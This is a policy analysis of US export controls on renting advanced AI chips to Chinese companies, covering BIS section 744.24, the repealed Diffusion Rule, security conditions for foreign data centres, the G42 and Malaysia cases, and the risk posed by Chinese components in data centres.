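Supporters also value access rules because they can be matched to the sensitivity of the work. An FCC listing blocks approval of a new device model for every buyer, from a shop running a website to a company training a leading AI model. Access rules can be stricter for the AI company. The Justice Department's data security programme, in force since April 2025, takes this approach. It restricts the access that Chinese employees, vendors and investors can have to Americans' sensitive personal data, mostly only above set quantities, but does not cover model weights as such.

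Sensitivity is harder to judge for AI chips, because the same cluster can run product recommendations one week and train a language model the next. An operator would have to keep checking what its customers do, whereas an FCC laboratory checks a device model once. The expense of checking may be modest for large rentals. At an illustrative price of two dollars per chip-hour, renting 760 H100s, the Nvidia chips that many data centres have bought since 2023, would cost about $13 million a year, and it is reasonable to expect an operator to investigate a customer spending that much. Checking everyone who rents a few chips for an afternoon would be far more burdensome.

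The quality of the checks also depends on who carries them out. The January 2026 conditions for chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register, make recipients responsible for screening their own remote users. A Chinese company then has to enforce an American restriction on other Chinese companies, perhaps against its own commercial interest.

Foreign governments may object to these US rules because they can restrict whom a Malaysian company serves from a data centre in Malaysia. The US needs those governments' help to identify customers' real owners and inspect sites, so resentment could weaken enforcement as well as diplomatic relations.

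Nvidia has argued for years that restrictions push Chinese customers towards Huawei and other domestic suppliers, which then gain revenue and experience. Supporters of controls reply that Chinese developers rent American chips because they cannot get enough comparable chips at home, so losing the rentals would slow them down until domestic supply catches up. Both effects are plausible, and which is larger depends on how fast Chinese production grows.

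### From shipments to rentals

For years, BIS did not treat renting out computing as an export. It took this position in a January 2009 advisory opinion and confirmed it in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A data centre could therefore let a customer in China use chips that required a licence to ship there. Letting foreign users run software on an American server was not an export either, as long as they could not download the code or receive controlled technology.

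BIS first restricted shipments of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and revised those controls a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The licence requirement for the overseas sites of companies headquartered in China dates from November 2023, but it did not stop those companies from renting chips from a Malaysian operator.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report when those customers trained very large models. It had not finished the rule when the Biden administration left office a year later.

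In its last week, the Biden administration published a much broader measure, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have extended licensing for advanced chips to the whole world and sorted countries into three tiers. Companies in 18 close allies and partners would have faced few limits, most other countries would have had quotas, and China and other embargoed countries would have remained almost entirely excluded. The rule also created the first export control on the weights of advanced closed models.

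The quotas were meant to stop China from getting through third countries what it could not buy directly, but they also restricted countries such as Switzerland and Poland. Chip and AI executives warned that the rule would hold back development, and European Union officials feared losing access to chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but days before then the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, partly because doing so would have damaged relations with dozens of countries in the second tier.

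BIS's decision to ignore the Diffusion Rule left it unclear whether exporters still had to follow the headquarters requirement for the most powerful chips. The rule had moved that requirement out of the section where BIS had put it in 2023, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance that exporters did still have to follow it. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the guidance as resolving an ambiguity rather than adding a new restriction.

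Congress was meanwhile considering a more direct solution, the Remote Access Security Act. It would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 so that the Commerce Department could control remote use of restricted technology as well as its physical movement. The House passed a version that lapsed in September 2024, and another in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The bill would let the department write rules but would not itself ban any rental.

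BIS's November rule relies on the department's existing authority over hardware exports, not on that bill. It restricts the delivery or transfer of chips that will serve certain customers. According to the Wiley alert, this narrows BIS's older position on cloud computing without completely reversing it. The rule also formally repeals the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licensing requirement, but BIS kept a few of the Diffusion Rule's provisions, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

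### How section 744.24 works

The main new control is section 744.24 of the export regulations. Suppose a data centre operator in Norway orders 2,000 H100s and plans to rent 1,000 of them to the Dutch subsidiary of a Chinese company.

The control covers advanced AI chips, computers containing them, and related software and technology. It applies to the H100s even though they are made in Taiwan, because the foreign direct product rule extends American export law to certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology. The usual exemption for foreign products with only a small share of controlled American content does not apply, so a server assembled in Europe around these chips is also covered.

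The licence requirement can arise when someone exports the chips, re-exports them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country. Shipping the chips to Norway meets this condition, but the requirement applies only if the party shipping them has "knowledge" that the data centre will provide a significant volume of computing to a restricted customer.

In export law, a company counts as knowing something if it is certain of it or aware that it is highly probable. Officials can also infer knowledge when a company ignores obvious warning signs or avoids asking questions, so the seller in the example could not protect itself by declining to ask who would rent the chips. BIS expects chip exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories to investigate their customers, including whether people in restricted countries indirectly own or control them.

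A customer is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of countries under an arms embargo. The list's more than 20 members include China, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, and US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China. The Dutch subsidiary is restricted because of its parent. A company owned and run by Chinese citizens from a genuine headquarters in Singapore would apparently not be restricted unless it had a Chinese parent company or was obtaining the computing for one. BIS tried to limit this weakness by covering computing that a data centre provides directly or indirectly, so a restricted customer should not be able to avoid the rule by renting through a reseller.

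The planned rental must also exceed 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), which 1,000 H100s do. BIS would then review the licence application case by case, with no stated presumption of refusal.

An exception covers commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. BIS does not consider them a comparable security threat. The exception spares some ordinary businesses, but an operator relying on it would need a way to tell that a Chinese customer was not using the same chips to train a language model.

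The control also covers later changes of use. If the Norwegian operator first rented all its chips to local banks and accepted the Chinese customer a year later, it would need a licence then. The same applies to an operator that bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export. Without this provision, an operator could avoid the licence requirement by signing the contract after the chips were delivered.

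Data centres that were providing this much computing to restricted customers before the rule appeared have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, 90 days after the rule's effective date of 19 November 2026. BIS says operators that continue without one "face future export restrictions". This threat matters most to operators that plan to expand or replace their chips, and those that already have all the chips they need may have less to lose.

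### The threshold in chips

TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs up to about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. Dividing 12,000,000 by that figure gives roughly 760 H100s.

Each new generation needs fewer chips to reach the threshold because the threshold stays fixed while chips get faster. It takes about 333 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200s. The number for Rubin, the next generation, is harder to determine because Nvidia publishes one four-bit speed for training and a higher one for running models, and the answer depends on which speed counts.

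| Nvidia chip | Trillions of operations per second | Bits per operation | Approximate TPP | Chips at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,800 | 760 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 8 | 36,000 | 333 |
| Rubin | 35,000 to 50,000 | 4 | 140,000 to 200,000 | 60 to 86 |

Nvidia sells both newer generations in racks of 72. It would take five Blackwell racks to exceed the threshold, while a single Rubin rack would approach or exceed it.

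A customer can still do a lot below this threshold. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the main training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 made for China, with the same speed for AI arithmetic but slower links between chips. A company renting 750 H100s continuously could match that total in a little over five months. Leading models now require far more computing, so the threshold hinders training them more than it hinders repeating older work or running a finished model for a moderate number of users.

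TPP also measures the chips' speed, not how long the customer uses them. On that measure alone, renting 750 H100s for a year would fall below the threshold and renting 800 for a week would exceed it, although the year-long rental provides about 49 times as much computing.

The Diffusion Rule set a comparable limit in its exception for small orders, which allowed a recipient up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. The new threshold is less than half as high, but it counts only the computing that goes to restricted customers, while the older exception counted every chip a recipient bought. Recipients with Chinese parent companies could not use the older exception.

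Operators cannot avoid the new threshold by splitting a rental between "linked data centres", because BIS adds their computing power together. Data centres are linked if they share resources, balance work between them and copy data as a single system. If an operator rents a Chinese company 400 H100s in Malaysia and 400 more in Thailand, neither site exceeds the threshold alone. But if the sites are linked, they provide about 12.7 million TPP together, and the operator needs a licence.

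Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. The firm treats those customers as a group, which implies that several small ones could together exceed the threshold.

A Chinese company could also rent 700 H100s from each of two unrelated operators. Section 744.24 seems to permit this, since it adds up linked facilities but not everything one customer rents worldwide. The split would slow training, because connections between distant sites are slower than those within a single site. Running a finished model is easier to divide, since each site can hold its own copy and serve different users.

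### Data centres inside the United States

BIS's wording is confusing at first about whether the rule covers American sites. The summary of the rule refers to "overseas data centers", but the explanation that follows refers to data centres "wherever located", which, read alone, could include one in Virginia.

"Wherever located" most likely means any country outside the US, so section 744.24 would not cover data centres inside it. The requirement applies to exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. The export regulations define an in-country transfer as a change of use or user within the same foreign country, so an American distributor that sells chips to a data centre in Virginia does none of the three. Bringing finished chips from Taiwan to Virginia is an import. BIS also describes the rule's purpose as controlling computing power in "foreign data centers".

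A Chinese company could therefore rent 2,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering this control, although sanctions or restrictions on a particular company might still apply. The rule could even make American sites more attractive to Chinese customers. US authorities can investigate those sites more easily than foreign ones, and American courts can order their operators to hand over records, but these powers help only if someone has a reason to investigate.

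The Remote Access Security Act could close this gap. It defines remote access by the user's connection to the technology and does not require a chip to cross a border, so the Commerce Department could write rules for data centres in both Virginia and Norway. The 2024 proposal on verifying cloud customers would also have covered American sites, but it would mainly have given the government information about foreign customers.

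### Five more countries

A separate part of the November rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. This applies regardless of who will rent the chips. BIS considers chips in these countries more likely than normal to be diverted, meaning secretly sent on to a prohibited destination or user. The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

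Companies headquartered in the US and their subsidiaries are exempt from this part if the exporter reports the transaction. An American cloud company can therefore equip a site in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor, but it would still need a licence under section 744.24 if it rented enough of the chips to Chinese companies.

The following table applies the different requirements to a few possible uses of H100s, assuming the sellers know the facts.

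| Location and operator | Customer | Licence required? |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia, American operator | Chinese company renting 2,000 chips | Apparently not, because no export takes place |
| Norway, Norwegian operator | Dutch subsidiary of a Chinese company renting 1,000 chips | Yes, under section 744.24 |
| Norway, Norwegian operator | Chinese company renting 500 chips, with no other restricted customers | No, because the rental is below the threshold |
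| Malaysia, American operator | Local banks only | No, if the exporter reports the transaction |
| Malaysia, Malaysian operator | Local banks only | Yes, because of the country |
| Norway, Chinese-owned operator | Local banks only | Yes, under the 2023 headquarters requirement |

Under the rule, Commerce will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions, stricter chip licensing or penalties for the foreign companies and people involved. This threat may persuade some governments to cooperate, but it also revives, for far fewer countries, the complaint about second-class treatment that helped end the Diffusion Rule. Thailand and Brazil are both formally major non-NATO allies of the US.

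Bureaucracy Times objects that BIS did not publish country-by-country evidence for its choice, and questions how much diversion new licences can prevent compared with better enforcement of existing controls. The second objection is the more serious one for section 744.24 as well. A smuggler who lies about a shipment's destination can also lie on a licence application, but the requirement gives officials a chance to ask about the customer before the chips leave.

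The rest of the rule concerns chip production. Factories and packaging companies must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted data centre chip unless they can show otherwise. BIS reduced the ways to overcome that presumption when the chip's designer, or the designer's parent company, is in certain countries. This should make it harder for Chinese companies to have their own AI chips made abroad instead of renting American ones, but it does not limit what factories in China can make.

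### Objections from lawyers and industry

The rule took effect the day it was published, before companies could comment on it. Johnson reports that Commerce used the 2018 export control law to skip the usual notice and comment period, and that agencies often reserve such interim final rules for emergencies. Advance notice could have given Chinese companies time to sign contracts and operators time to stock up on chips. But The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* shows that the industry was expecting the rule, so the surprise was limited. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS may revise the rule in response.

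The rule has also drawn criticism because BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations responded, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). BIS officials will still have to interpret the rule and decide on licences.

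Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of adding up linked data centres as key issues for companies to raise in their comments. Cloud companies commonly connect their sites so that one can take over if another fails. It is hard to tell when sites linked this way become "a unified whole", and an operator that guesses wrong may have supplied a Chinese customer illegally.

The firm also sees room to contest some of BIS's statements about the past legal status of existing data centres that Chinese companies use remotely. BIS writes that exporters already needed a licence to supply advanced chips "for" companies with Chinese headquarters. If "for" covers chips that a foreign operator bought to serve a Chinese tenant, some earlier deliveries may have been unlawful. Operators could answer that BIS had twice advised that providing computing was not subject to its rules. The dispute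 may discourage some operators from applying for a licence by February, since applying would reveal the earlier service to BIS.

The knowledge test also creates difficulty for sellers, because a chipmaker may be several transactions away from the company that rents the chips and must rely on what distributors and data centre operators tell it. Cautious sellers may refuse any operator with Chinese customers, including those below the threshold or within the recommender exception. Less careful sellers may accept a signed assurance and ask little more. BIS could reduce both problems by explaining which checks it considers sufficient.

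Even a well-enforced rule would leave much to the government's discretion, because BIS decides licence applications case by case and could refuse almost all of them or approve many with conditions. The administration shelved its restrictions on Chinese data centre equipment before a planned meeting with Xi Jinping, and it could relax its licensing decisions for similar reasons without amending section 744.24.

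## Data centres abroad, where US rules have applied both tests

When a Malaysian or Emirati company wants American chips, BIS can use the terms of its approval to influence which equipment the company buys and whom it serves. BIS's fullest attempt at this was a set of conditions issued in January 2025, called Supplement No. 10, which required data centre operators to give up certain Chinese equipment and to vet their owners, staff and customers.

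Some analysts favour combining the two approaches. IAPS, which consulted 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, wants a security standard for AI data centres that starts from current best practice and gradually becomes strict enough to stop attacks by a capable state. Governments could then write the standard into their purchasing rules and export conditions. IAPS also wants the Commerce Department to discourage Chinese components through the ICTS rules and the conditions it sets for operators to get American chips.

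The case for combining equipment rules with access rules is that equipment rules do nothing about a hostile technician, and access rules do nothing about a controller tampered with at the factory. IAPS adds that because a breach may harm national security and competitors as well as the company itself, the company will probably spend too little on security unless governments intervene.

The main objection is that buyers who find the combined conditions too burdensome may turn to a Chinese supplier that imposes none. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made a similar argument against the AI Diffusion Rule in February 2025, warning that it would help China spread its AI technology abroad as it had done with 5G networks. But he mainly objected to limits on how many chips American companies could install in second-tier countries. Operators can meet a requirement for guards by spending more, but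 they can't do the same with a limit on chips.

The objection also depends on how many chips Chinese suppliers can export. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all of them would go to customers in China. Buyers abroad had few Chinese chips to turn to at the time. The threat to switch becomes more credible as Chinese production grows, so conditions that carried little risk for the United States in 2025 could carry more later.

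### How an operator became a trusted buyer

A validated end user (VEU) is a company that the US government approves in advance, so that suppliers can ship it controlled goods without applying for a licence each time. The programme originally served companies in India and China. In October 2024, BIS extended it to data centres, except those in China and other countries under a US arms embargo (*Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, Federal Register, 2024).

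BIS added Supplement No. 10 in January 2025 as part of the Diffusion Rule. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule created two kinds of data centre VEU. Companies from the United States or certain allied countries could become "universal" VEUs, which could build data centres almost anywhere under a single authorisation. Companies from any country not under an arms embargo could become "national" VEUs, but their authorisations covered only specified locations. National VEUs outside the closest allies also needed an arrangement between their government and the US government.

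Universal VEUs also faced limits on quantity. An American company could not put more than half of its AI computing power outside the United States. A company from an allied country could put no more than a quarter of its computing power outside the allied group, and no more than 7 percent in any one country there. These limits did not make individual sites more secure. Smith's objection fits them better than any other part of the package, because they applied even to companies that met every security condition.

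### Which Chinese equipment the operator had to give up

Only one of the supplement's 19 paragraphs contains an origin test. It required an operator to show that it had "eliminated supply chain dependencies" on advanced AI chips and advanced networking equipment from companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. BIS defined the advanced networking equipment by four export-control categories. The operator also had to end its dependence on any equipment or service on the FCC's Covered List.

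For chips and networking equipment, the supplement's rule depended on where the producer had its headquarters, not where the factory was. A Huawei switch assembled in Malaysia would therefore have counted against the operator, while an American company's switch assembled in China would not.

The wording leaves some doubt about how much equipment an operator would have had to remove, because "dependencies" might mean every Chinese switch or only those the operator could not easily replace. The condition also seems to apply to the whole company, not just the building where the American chips would go. If so, a telecoms group that ran its mobile network on Huawei equipment might have struggled to qualify even if its data centre contained none.

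The supplement does not mention transformers, switchgear, batteries or cooling equipment, so an operator could have bought all of these from Chinese companies and still passed. It also omits server motherboards and their baseboard management controllers, although a controller gives an intruder far more direct access to a computer than a transformer does. BIS may have concentrated on chips and networks because they handle model data, or because it wanted to deny Chinese chipmakers customers abroad. The second aim would explain why AI chips come first in a paragraph headed "Foreign Technology Ties".

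Optical transceivers are harder to classify. The supplement lists export categories instead of devices, and a simple transceiver that does no encryption may fall into a category that is not listed.

The supplement does not freeze the Covered List as it stood in January 2025, when it named only particular companies, so each later addition would also apply to VEUs. When the FCC added foreign-produced inverters in July 2026, a Malaysian operator would, on a literal reading, have had to stop depending on networked inverters from Germany, or from Malaysia itself. BIS probably did not intend this result, which arises because an origin test written for the American market counts the host country's own products as foreign.

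| Equipment | Treatment under Supplement No. 10 |
|---|---|
| Huawei AI chips | Operator must end its dependence on them |
| Chinese company's advanced network switch | Same, if it falls into one of the four export categories |
| American company's switch, made in China | Allowed, unless it is on the Covered List |
| Chinese optical transceiver | Depends on its export category |
| Chinese transformers, switchgear and chillers | Not mentioned |
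| Networked inverters that work alongside the grid | Not mentioned by name, but covered through the Covered List from July 2026 if made outside the United States |

VEUs also had to follow any decision Commerce made under its ICTS rules, so a single US restriction on Chinese data centre equipment could have applied to sites in many countries. This is close to what IAPS recommends. But Commerce shelved the restriction it was preparing, which left few restrictions for VEUs to apply abroad.

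### Owners, staff, guards and customers

The access tests were much more detailed and began with the operator's owners. BIS would check for Chinese ownership, control or influence using the criteria that the US government applies to contractors handling classified information. It would also consider the operator's finances, its record on unauthorised technology transfer and any intelligence concerns about its managers. Operators had to report shareholdings and loans from Chinese companies, except for investments below 1 percent or $1 million, whichever was lower, in companies listed mainly on an allied country's stock exchange.

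The rules for staff depended on a person's past employers. People who had worked for the Chinese government, military or intelligence services, or for a company on the Entity List, could not enter the data centre without an escort. The Entity List is the US list of foreign organisations subject to special export restrictions. Huawei has been on it since 2019, so a Malaysian engineer who had once worked for Huawei could not have worked there unescorted. An engineer who had worked for an unlisted Chinese company could still qualify for unescorted access after additional vetting of any continuing ties.

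This is a sensible precaution for people who can touch the servers, but it could be expensive in places where Huawei has trained or employed many of the local network engineers. The operator would have to recruit from a smaller group or pay for escorts. Escorts are useful only if they understand what the engineer is doing, and a lack of that understanding was the weakness of Microsoft's arrangement for Pentagon systems.

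Every VEU site needed either a 24-hour guard patrol or an intrusion detection system that would bring a response within 15 minutes. Server rooms could not have windows. Operators also had to meet the security controls that the US government requires of cloud services handling its most sensitive unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Outside assessment matters because BIS has too few staff abroad to inspect many data centres regularly.

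Operators had to log and monitor how people used their systems. They also had to keep the weights of advanced closed models on devices that no other organisation used, and limit how quickly data could leave through any interface with access to those weights.

Several conditions applied to the chips themselves. An operator could not transfer advanced chips to a company located or headquartered in China without permission from BIS. It had to work with the supplier on a secure chain of custody during delivery, inspect the chips when they arrived, and report theft or tampering within 30 days. Twice a year it had to account for its chips at each site, including those it had lost, resold or scrapped. It also needed a plan to prevent anyone, possibly including the host government, from seizing them. An inspector could compare these reports with the chips in the racks, which is more reliable than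 asking what each chip is doing.

A VEU needed permission to train the largest closed models for a customer headquartered outside the allied group, but it could rent out chips for running finished models. BIS said it would prohibit such rentals only if it placed equivalent restrictions on computing inside the United States. A Chinese company could therefore have rented a VEU's chips to run models for its users, provided it had no military or intelligence role and was not otherwise restricted. Section 744.24 later restricted large rentals for running models too, without a matching limit on sites in the United States.

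Together, the access tests would have removed some of the danger from equipment the origin test ignored. Vetting staff makes it harder for a technician to exploit a Chinese cooling controller from inside the building. The supplement also required tools to detect tampering and an analysis of weaknesses in equipment and procedures, and a careful assessor could have extended that analysis to the power supply. But it did not require operators to disconnect a Chinese manufacturer's remote maintenance link to a transformer or chiller.

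### The version of October 2024

The original data centre programme gave BIS more freedom. Applicants described their security arrangements, listed their current and potential customers and explained how much computing power each intended use would need. BIS and the Departments of Defense, Energy and State then judged each application, and BIS set out the conditions in a letter to each successful applicant. The operator's government also had to give assurances about how the technology would be used.

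This version put less emphasis on Chinese equipment. The applicant needed a plan to keep prohibited technology and vendors out of its supply chain, but did not have to prove that it no longer depended on defined categories of Chinese chips and switches. The example conditions in the Federal Register notice were mostly about access. They included on-site inspections, a ban on access for people working for countries of concern, and a promise not to give such countries or their companies computing power above set thresholds. Section 744.24 introduced a condition similar to the last one two years later.

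Letters to individual operators let BIS tailor equipment requirements to each company. It could ask one company to replace a Chinese-made transformer that would take a year to repair, and let another with spare transformers keep the same model. Published conditions are more predictable, which matters to a company deciding whether to spend billions on a site. They also make it harder for a government to complain that BIS has treated its companies worse than a neighbouring country's.

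### What survived the repeal

Supplement No. 10's baseline security obligations for VEUs were not due to start until 15 January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), eight months after BIS gave up on enforcing the Diffusion Rule. The supplement is therefore good evidence of what officials wanted from foreign operators, but not of whether those operators would have complied or bought Chinese chips instead.

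BIS decided not to enforce the rule but did not repeal it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined that decision. The law firm Pillsbury then advised that the rule, including its changes to the VEU programme, remained legally in effect and that companies had to decide for themselves how much risk to take. The Code of Federal Regulations still included *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* in late August 2026.

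According to Morrison Foerster, BIS formally repealed most of the rule in November 2026 but kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule and a licence exception for companies that manufacture advanced chips and related products. BIS removed the export category for the weights of advanced closed models.

It is less clear what happened to the VEU programme. Gayed (2026), in the investment newsletter article *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, reports that BIS removed the data centre VEU framework from the regulations, but elsewhere says that it removed the programme's "caps", which would be a much smaller change. Deleting the whole framework would have ended the October 2024 version too, whereas reversing only the Diffusion Rule's amendments may have restored it.

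Supplement No. 10 almost certainly no longer operates. It came from the Diffusion Rule, and many of its paragraphs rely on that rule's list of allied countries or its category for model weights. Gayed reports that BIS deleted both. Without them, the conditions on where a VEU could train models or store weights would make no sense.

BIS can still apply both tests through individual licences. Morrison Foerster reports that the November rule restored the earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries, one of which includes the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Licence conditions are usually confidential, so outsiders will find it harder to judge whether BIS treats operators consistently.

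### Microsoft, G42 and chips for the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates faced the choice between Chinese and American equipment before BIS wrote it into a regulation. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had worked with Huawei and invested in Chinese companies. In 2023 the US government began to require licences for advanced chips sent to the Emirates. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, then chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, asked the Commerce Department to consider restricting G42 because of its links to China.

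G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, had told the Financial Times the month before that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work closely with both sides. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Brad Smith joined its board. The New York Times reported that G42 had agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations, under a security arrangement the companies had worked out in talks with the US government.

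The deal also restricted access. Microsoft executives told Reuters in May 2024 that G42 would check who was using Microsoft's technology and would not let Chinese companies train models with it. They were considering separate, restricted areas inside Emirati data centres to protect chips and model weights. The deal therefore contained the main elements of Supplement No. 10 several months before BIS published it.

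G42 is the clearest example of a foreign company choosing American chips over Chinese equipment when it could not have both. But along with the prospect of chips, it received a large investment and a partnership with Microsoft, which most operators could not expect. No public, independent inspection shows how much Huawei equipment G42 removed.

Talks on selling American F-35 fighter jets to the Emirates stalled in 2021, partly because Washington was worried about Huawei equipment in the country's 5G networks. Removing Huawei equipment from one company's data centres costs far less than rebuilding a national phone network. This suggests that an origin condition covering only the data centre is more likely to succeed than one covering everything a telecoms group owns. Supplement No. 10 could be read as imposing the broader condition.

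The Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule but continued to bargain over access. During Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the two governments announced a planned five-gigawatt data centre campus. The Commerce Department said the Emirates would prevent the diversion of American technology and that only large American cloud companies and other approved providers would have access to the computing. In November 2025 the department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. It said both would have to meet strict security and reporting requirements.

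The public announcements about the Gulf data centres focused on who would run and use them, and said little about where the transformers or cooling systems would come from. The administration may have put unpublished equipment conditions in the licences. If it did not, the Gulf sites face a narrower origin test than Feith and other supporters of a ban want for sites in the United States.

### Huawei's chips and the Malaysian project

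On 13 May 2025, the day it announced the end of the Diffusion Rule, BIS also tried to discourage the use of Chinese AI chips worldwide. It said in a press release that "using Huawei Ascend chips anywhere in the world violates U.S. export controls". Ascend is Huawei's line of AI accelerators and the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips.

BIS soon replaced that sentence with a warning about the risks of using advanced Chinese chips, including certain Ascend models. The underlying guidance named the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D and said Huawei had probably designed or produced them with American technology and without the required licences. American export law prohibits people from buying, financing or using an item if they know someone has violated the rules in connection with it. A Malaysian company with an Ascend server could therefore face penalties even if neither the company nor the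 server had ever been in the United States.

The rewording brought the public statement closer to the legal argument. A company breaks this rule only if it has the necessary knowledge, and BIS had said that a violation was likely but had not proved one for every chip. The practical warning hardly changed, because a buyer who had read the guidance could no longer easily claim ignorance.

The guidance resembles an origin-based ban, but BIS based it on how Huawei had made the Ascend chips, not on a claim that they contained backdoors. The same reasoning would not extend to a Chinese transformer, or to a Chinese chip made without controlled American technology. China's Ministry of Commerce responded that anyone who helped enforce the measure might be breaking Chinese law. A company with business in both countries then risked US penalties if it used the chips and Chinese penalties if it publicly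 refused to.

The guidance was one of three documents that BIS issued that day. According to Kharon, a company that sells information on sanctions risk, the documents together meant that businesses would have to look for hidden Chinese ownership and verify what customers told them about their use of American chips. BIS was warning foreign operators about both Chinese chips and Chinese customers, although it had just abandoned the rule that covered both in a single set of conditions.

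On 19 May 2025 Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that the country would be the first outside China to deploy Huawei's Ascend servers at a national scale, with 3,000 units by 2026. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, cited the announcement as a sign that China was ready to export a complete set of AI technology. Teo's office retracted the remarks within days. Malaysia's trade ministry said the government had not developed or endorsed the project, and Huawei said it had not sold Ascend chips in the country.

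The episode is weak evidence for either side of the argument about stacked conditions. Critics of strict conditions can point out that Malaysia, which the Diffusion Rule had placed in the second tier, was at least considering a Chinese supplier. Supporters can answer that it backed away almost immediately, when American chips were at stake. But the project was small compared with Malaysia's purchases of Nvidia chips and may never have had firm government support. The announcement also came after Washington had dropped the Diffusion Rule, so it is hard to present as a reaction to the rule's conditions.

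Malaysia then moved towards the American position on access by requiring companies, from July 2025, to give notice before exporting American AI chips or moving them through the country. BIS still included Malaysia in the licence requirement of November 2026, so it can now set conditions on equipment whenever a Malaysian-owned data centre orders advanced chips. American cloud companies operating in Malaysia are exempt from that requirement and could install the same Chinese transformers without having to discuss them with BIS.

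## Whether Chinese components could be used to spy on or shut down a data centre

An American cloud company can install Chinese transformers in Malaysia without consulting BIS, but this matters only if someone in China could use them to spy on the data centre or shut it down. Supporters of origin bans think the possibility of a hidden function is reason enough to exclude a device, since nobody can be sure of finding one. Supporters of access-based controls think a device is mostly harmless if outsiders cannot reach it and it cannot send anything out. The risk depends a good deal on the device.

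### What the attacker needs

An attack through a component requires a hidden function, or a flaw that the attacker knows about and the operator does not. Something, usually a signal, has to activate it. The component must also have access to something valuable, such as unencrypted data, the controls of a server or the power supply. For spying, the attacker also needs a way to send data out.

Some cheap Chinese routers meet all of these conditions as sold. *ENDLESSDOORS Is Phoning Home. Pick Up*, by Baines, published by the security company VulnCheck in August 2026, reported that 20 models from Zbtlink, a brand of Shenzhen Zhibotong Electronics, contained a disguised program that contacts an outside server and carries out any command it receives. The router opens the connection itself, so a firewall that blocks only incoming connections does not stop it. Baines took control of a test router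 by impersonating the server.

Zbtlink denied malicious intent and called the program an after-sales maintenance feature, but it withdrew the firmware and promised fixes, according to TechRadar's *Another top router maker accused of firmware having backdoors*. VulnCheck later found two more implants in the company's firmware. Tom's Hardware's *Security researchers find surveillance implants in Chinese-made routers sold worldwide* reported that the surveillance seemed to be aimed at users inside China. These routers serve homes, offices and vehicles, not data centres, and nobody has shown that the Chinese state ordered the program or used it. Still, this is the best-documented public case of Chinese equipment shipping with a remote-control function, because VulnCheck listed the models and published digital fingerprints of the files so others could check.

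A ban would have kept these routers out, and access controls that block unapproved outgoing connections would have cut them off from their server. The table shows what each approach does about each condition.

| What the attack needs | Origin-based ban | Other controls |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden function | Keeps out functions that a Chinese maker or factory added, but not flaws or tampering in other equipment | Testing finds some; access controls leave them in place |
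| A signal to start it | No effect on the equipment that remains | Blocking remote maintenance and isolating the network stop most outside commands, but not a timer or a hidden radio |
| Something valuable within reach | No effect on the equipment that remains | Encryption hides data from devices that only carry it; isolation limits how far an intruder can move |
| A way out, for spying | No effect on the equipment that remains | Blocking unapproved outgoing connections stops most routes, but not a hidden radio |

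One advantage of a ban is that it does not depend on the operator being careful every day. If a technician connects an isolated network to the internet for convenience and forgets to disconnect it, someone could use that connection to reach a Chinese device on the network, unless a ban had kept the device from being installed.

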